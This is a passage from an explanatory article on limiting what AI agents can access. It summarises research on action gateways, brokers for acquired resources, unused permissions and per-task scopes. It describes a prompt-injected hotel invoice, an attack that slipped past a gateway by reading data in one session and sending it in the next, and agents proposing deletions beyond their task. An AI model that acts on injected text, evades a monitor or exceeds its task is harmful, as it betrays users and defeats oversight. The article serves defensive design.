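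The zeros in the table depend on someone anticipating the dangerous combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. Each set of tests had its own list of three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences. A company would have to write such lists for its own tools, without a benchmark to show what it had missed.

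Muruaga also designed attacks targeting the gateway. Of 24 variants aimed at a prohibited outcome, 23 failed. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in the next, which worked because the gateway starts a new record each session. An expense agent that keeps notes between sessions would be vulnerable to this attack.

The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusal and to 58.8% with simulated approval.

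The hardest part for Maya would be that her real task requires both actions in the forbidden pair, since the agent reads invoices and then writes to suppliers. Muruaga allows a forbidden pair when the declared purpose explicitly authorises both actions. This would make the agent useful again, but it would also let the hotel's attack through unless the declaration restricts which addresses the agent may write to.

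### Resources the agent obtains along the way

An agent can also obtain new credentials, accounts or computers during a task. Suppose Maya may spend $20 on a cloud computer to process scanned receipts. Her agent orders one, and the order, price and payment are all correct. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential that can read all 10,000 invoices. The computer sends requests to the invoice system under its own identity, so a check on Maya's entitlements no longer applies.

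In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to obtain a resource shouldn't automatically include permission to use it. In their design, a broker receives the resource and holds it in quarantine. The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, then decides whether the agent may have it, given everything the agent already controls. The agent gets only a reference to the resource, and the broker checks again at each use.

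Spending limits can't replace this decision, because an agent could open four free accounts when the company meant to allow one, or get a purchase refunded and keep a working credential. Zhu and Wang therefore count what the agent can still use, and new paperwork under the same owner and policy doesn't reset the count. Their rules can also cover combinations, for example by letting an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both.

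Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 simulated cases involving paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. It accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected client software from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini, to a broker that started programs in isolated containers on a local machine. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. Scripts supplied the requests, and no cloud provider took part, so the tests show that the rules work as written on cases they chose themselves.

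In practice, the main obstacle may be getting the provider to cooperate. The broker needs a way to keep the resource unusable during the inspection, and reliable information about what the resource can do. Zhu and Wang compared 32 public specifications and related sources with the 39 pieces of information their decision requires, and no single source supplied all 39. Until providers offer more, a company can use a cruder rule that lets agents create only a few preset types of resource, none with wider access than the user has.

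### Users who have more access than they need

All these risks grow with the user's permissions, and many users have far more than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions and opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. The report also found that 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

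Much of the 96% figure comes from accounts that nobody used. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the period, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. Oso also counts a permission as fully used if the worker reads a single document with it. If Maya opened 12 of her 400 invoices, her permission to read invoices would count as 100% used, though she had opened only 3% of them. The 9% figure is therefore a better guide to how many unneeded records an agent could reach.

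Some of the unused access may still be necessary, for example for an annual audit or to cover for a colleague. Both companies sell access-control products, and Oso acknowledges that the data comes from organisations that already invest in such tools. Palo Alto Networks (2026) surveyed more than 2,900 security decision-makers and also reports a figure of 96%. That figure measures opinion rather than permissions, because it is the share who said that staff have far more access than their roles require.

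Removing unused permissions reduces the risk from agents without any new technology, and it also helps when someone steals an employee's password. But the permissions a user does need may still be more than an agent needs for one task. Maya needs all 400 invoices over a year, even if her agent needs only 12 of them today.

### Should limits be set for each task?

That difference between a year and a day is the main argument for separate limits on each task. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer OAuth scopes can't provide such limits, because there are too many possible amounts and recipients, and the agent often works them out only during the task. Under their proposal, giving the agent a concrete task authorises exactly the operations it requires. The hotel's email would fail because matching receipts doesn't require it.

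Critics of this approach object that people rarely state tasks precisely enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which leaves open how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable and who may see the traveller's identity documents. By contrast, the company has already decided Maya's entitlements and the invoice system can enforce them, so they limit the damage however badly she words her request.

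Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, provide the best evidence on this dispute. They gave 128 software maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which use a second model to approve or block the agent's actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only her own. The checking models approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the task in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered. Using a stronger checking model didn't reliably help.

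Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which part of the software it covered. On the same actions, the rate of wrongful approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no actions outside the limits.

Both sides can use this result. Explicit limits for a task clearly work, but Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, which a real user doesn't have. Some of the missing rules could have been entitlements. For example, a file system can always stop people from deleting their colleagues' files, but it can't permanently forbid a user to delete files from one part of the software if the user needs to do that next week.

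Other ways of setting the limits have had mixed results. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model assigned permissions to 60 artificial workplace tasks and agreed with human labels on 97.1% of the decisions. Reviewers then settled the disagreements, attributing half of them to human error, which raised the agreement to 98.8%. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which ten leading models gave tasks substantially more access than they needed, especially when the requests were incomplete. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), standing rules written by the participants allowed more actions outside the task than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

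Task limits can work alongside entitlements, which make it much safer to experiment with task limits because the entitlements still apply if a model sets a task limit too wide. The model should set the task limit using only Maya's request and the company's own records, because using the text of invoice 231 would let the hotel influence the limit.

Task limits are most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and outside emails. They are also easier to write for a job that repeats. For Maya's weekly receipts, the company could decide once that the agent may email only supplier addresses the company has on file. That would stop the hotel's email to an unknown address, but not one to the hotel's own address. To prevent that too, the company could have the agent fill in a standard message containing only the supplier's invoice number and a reason chosen from a list.
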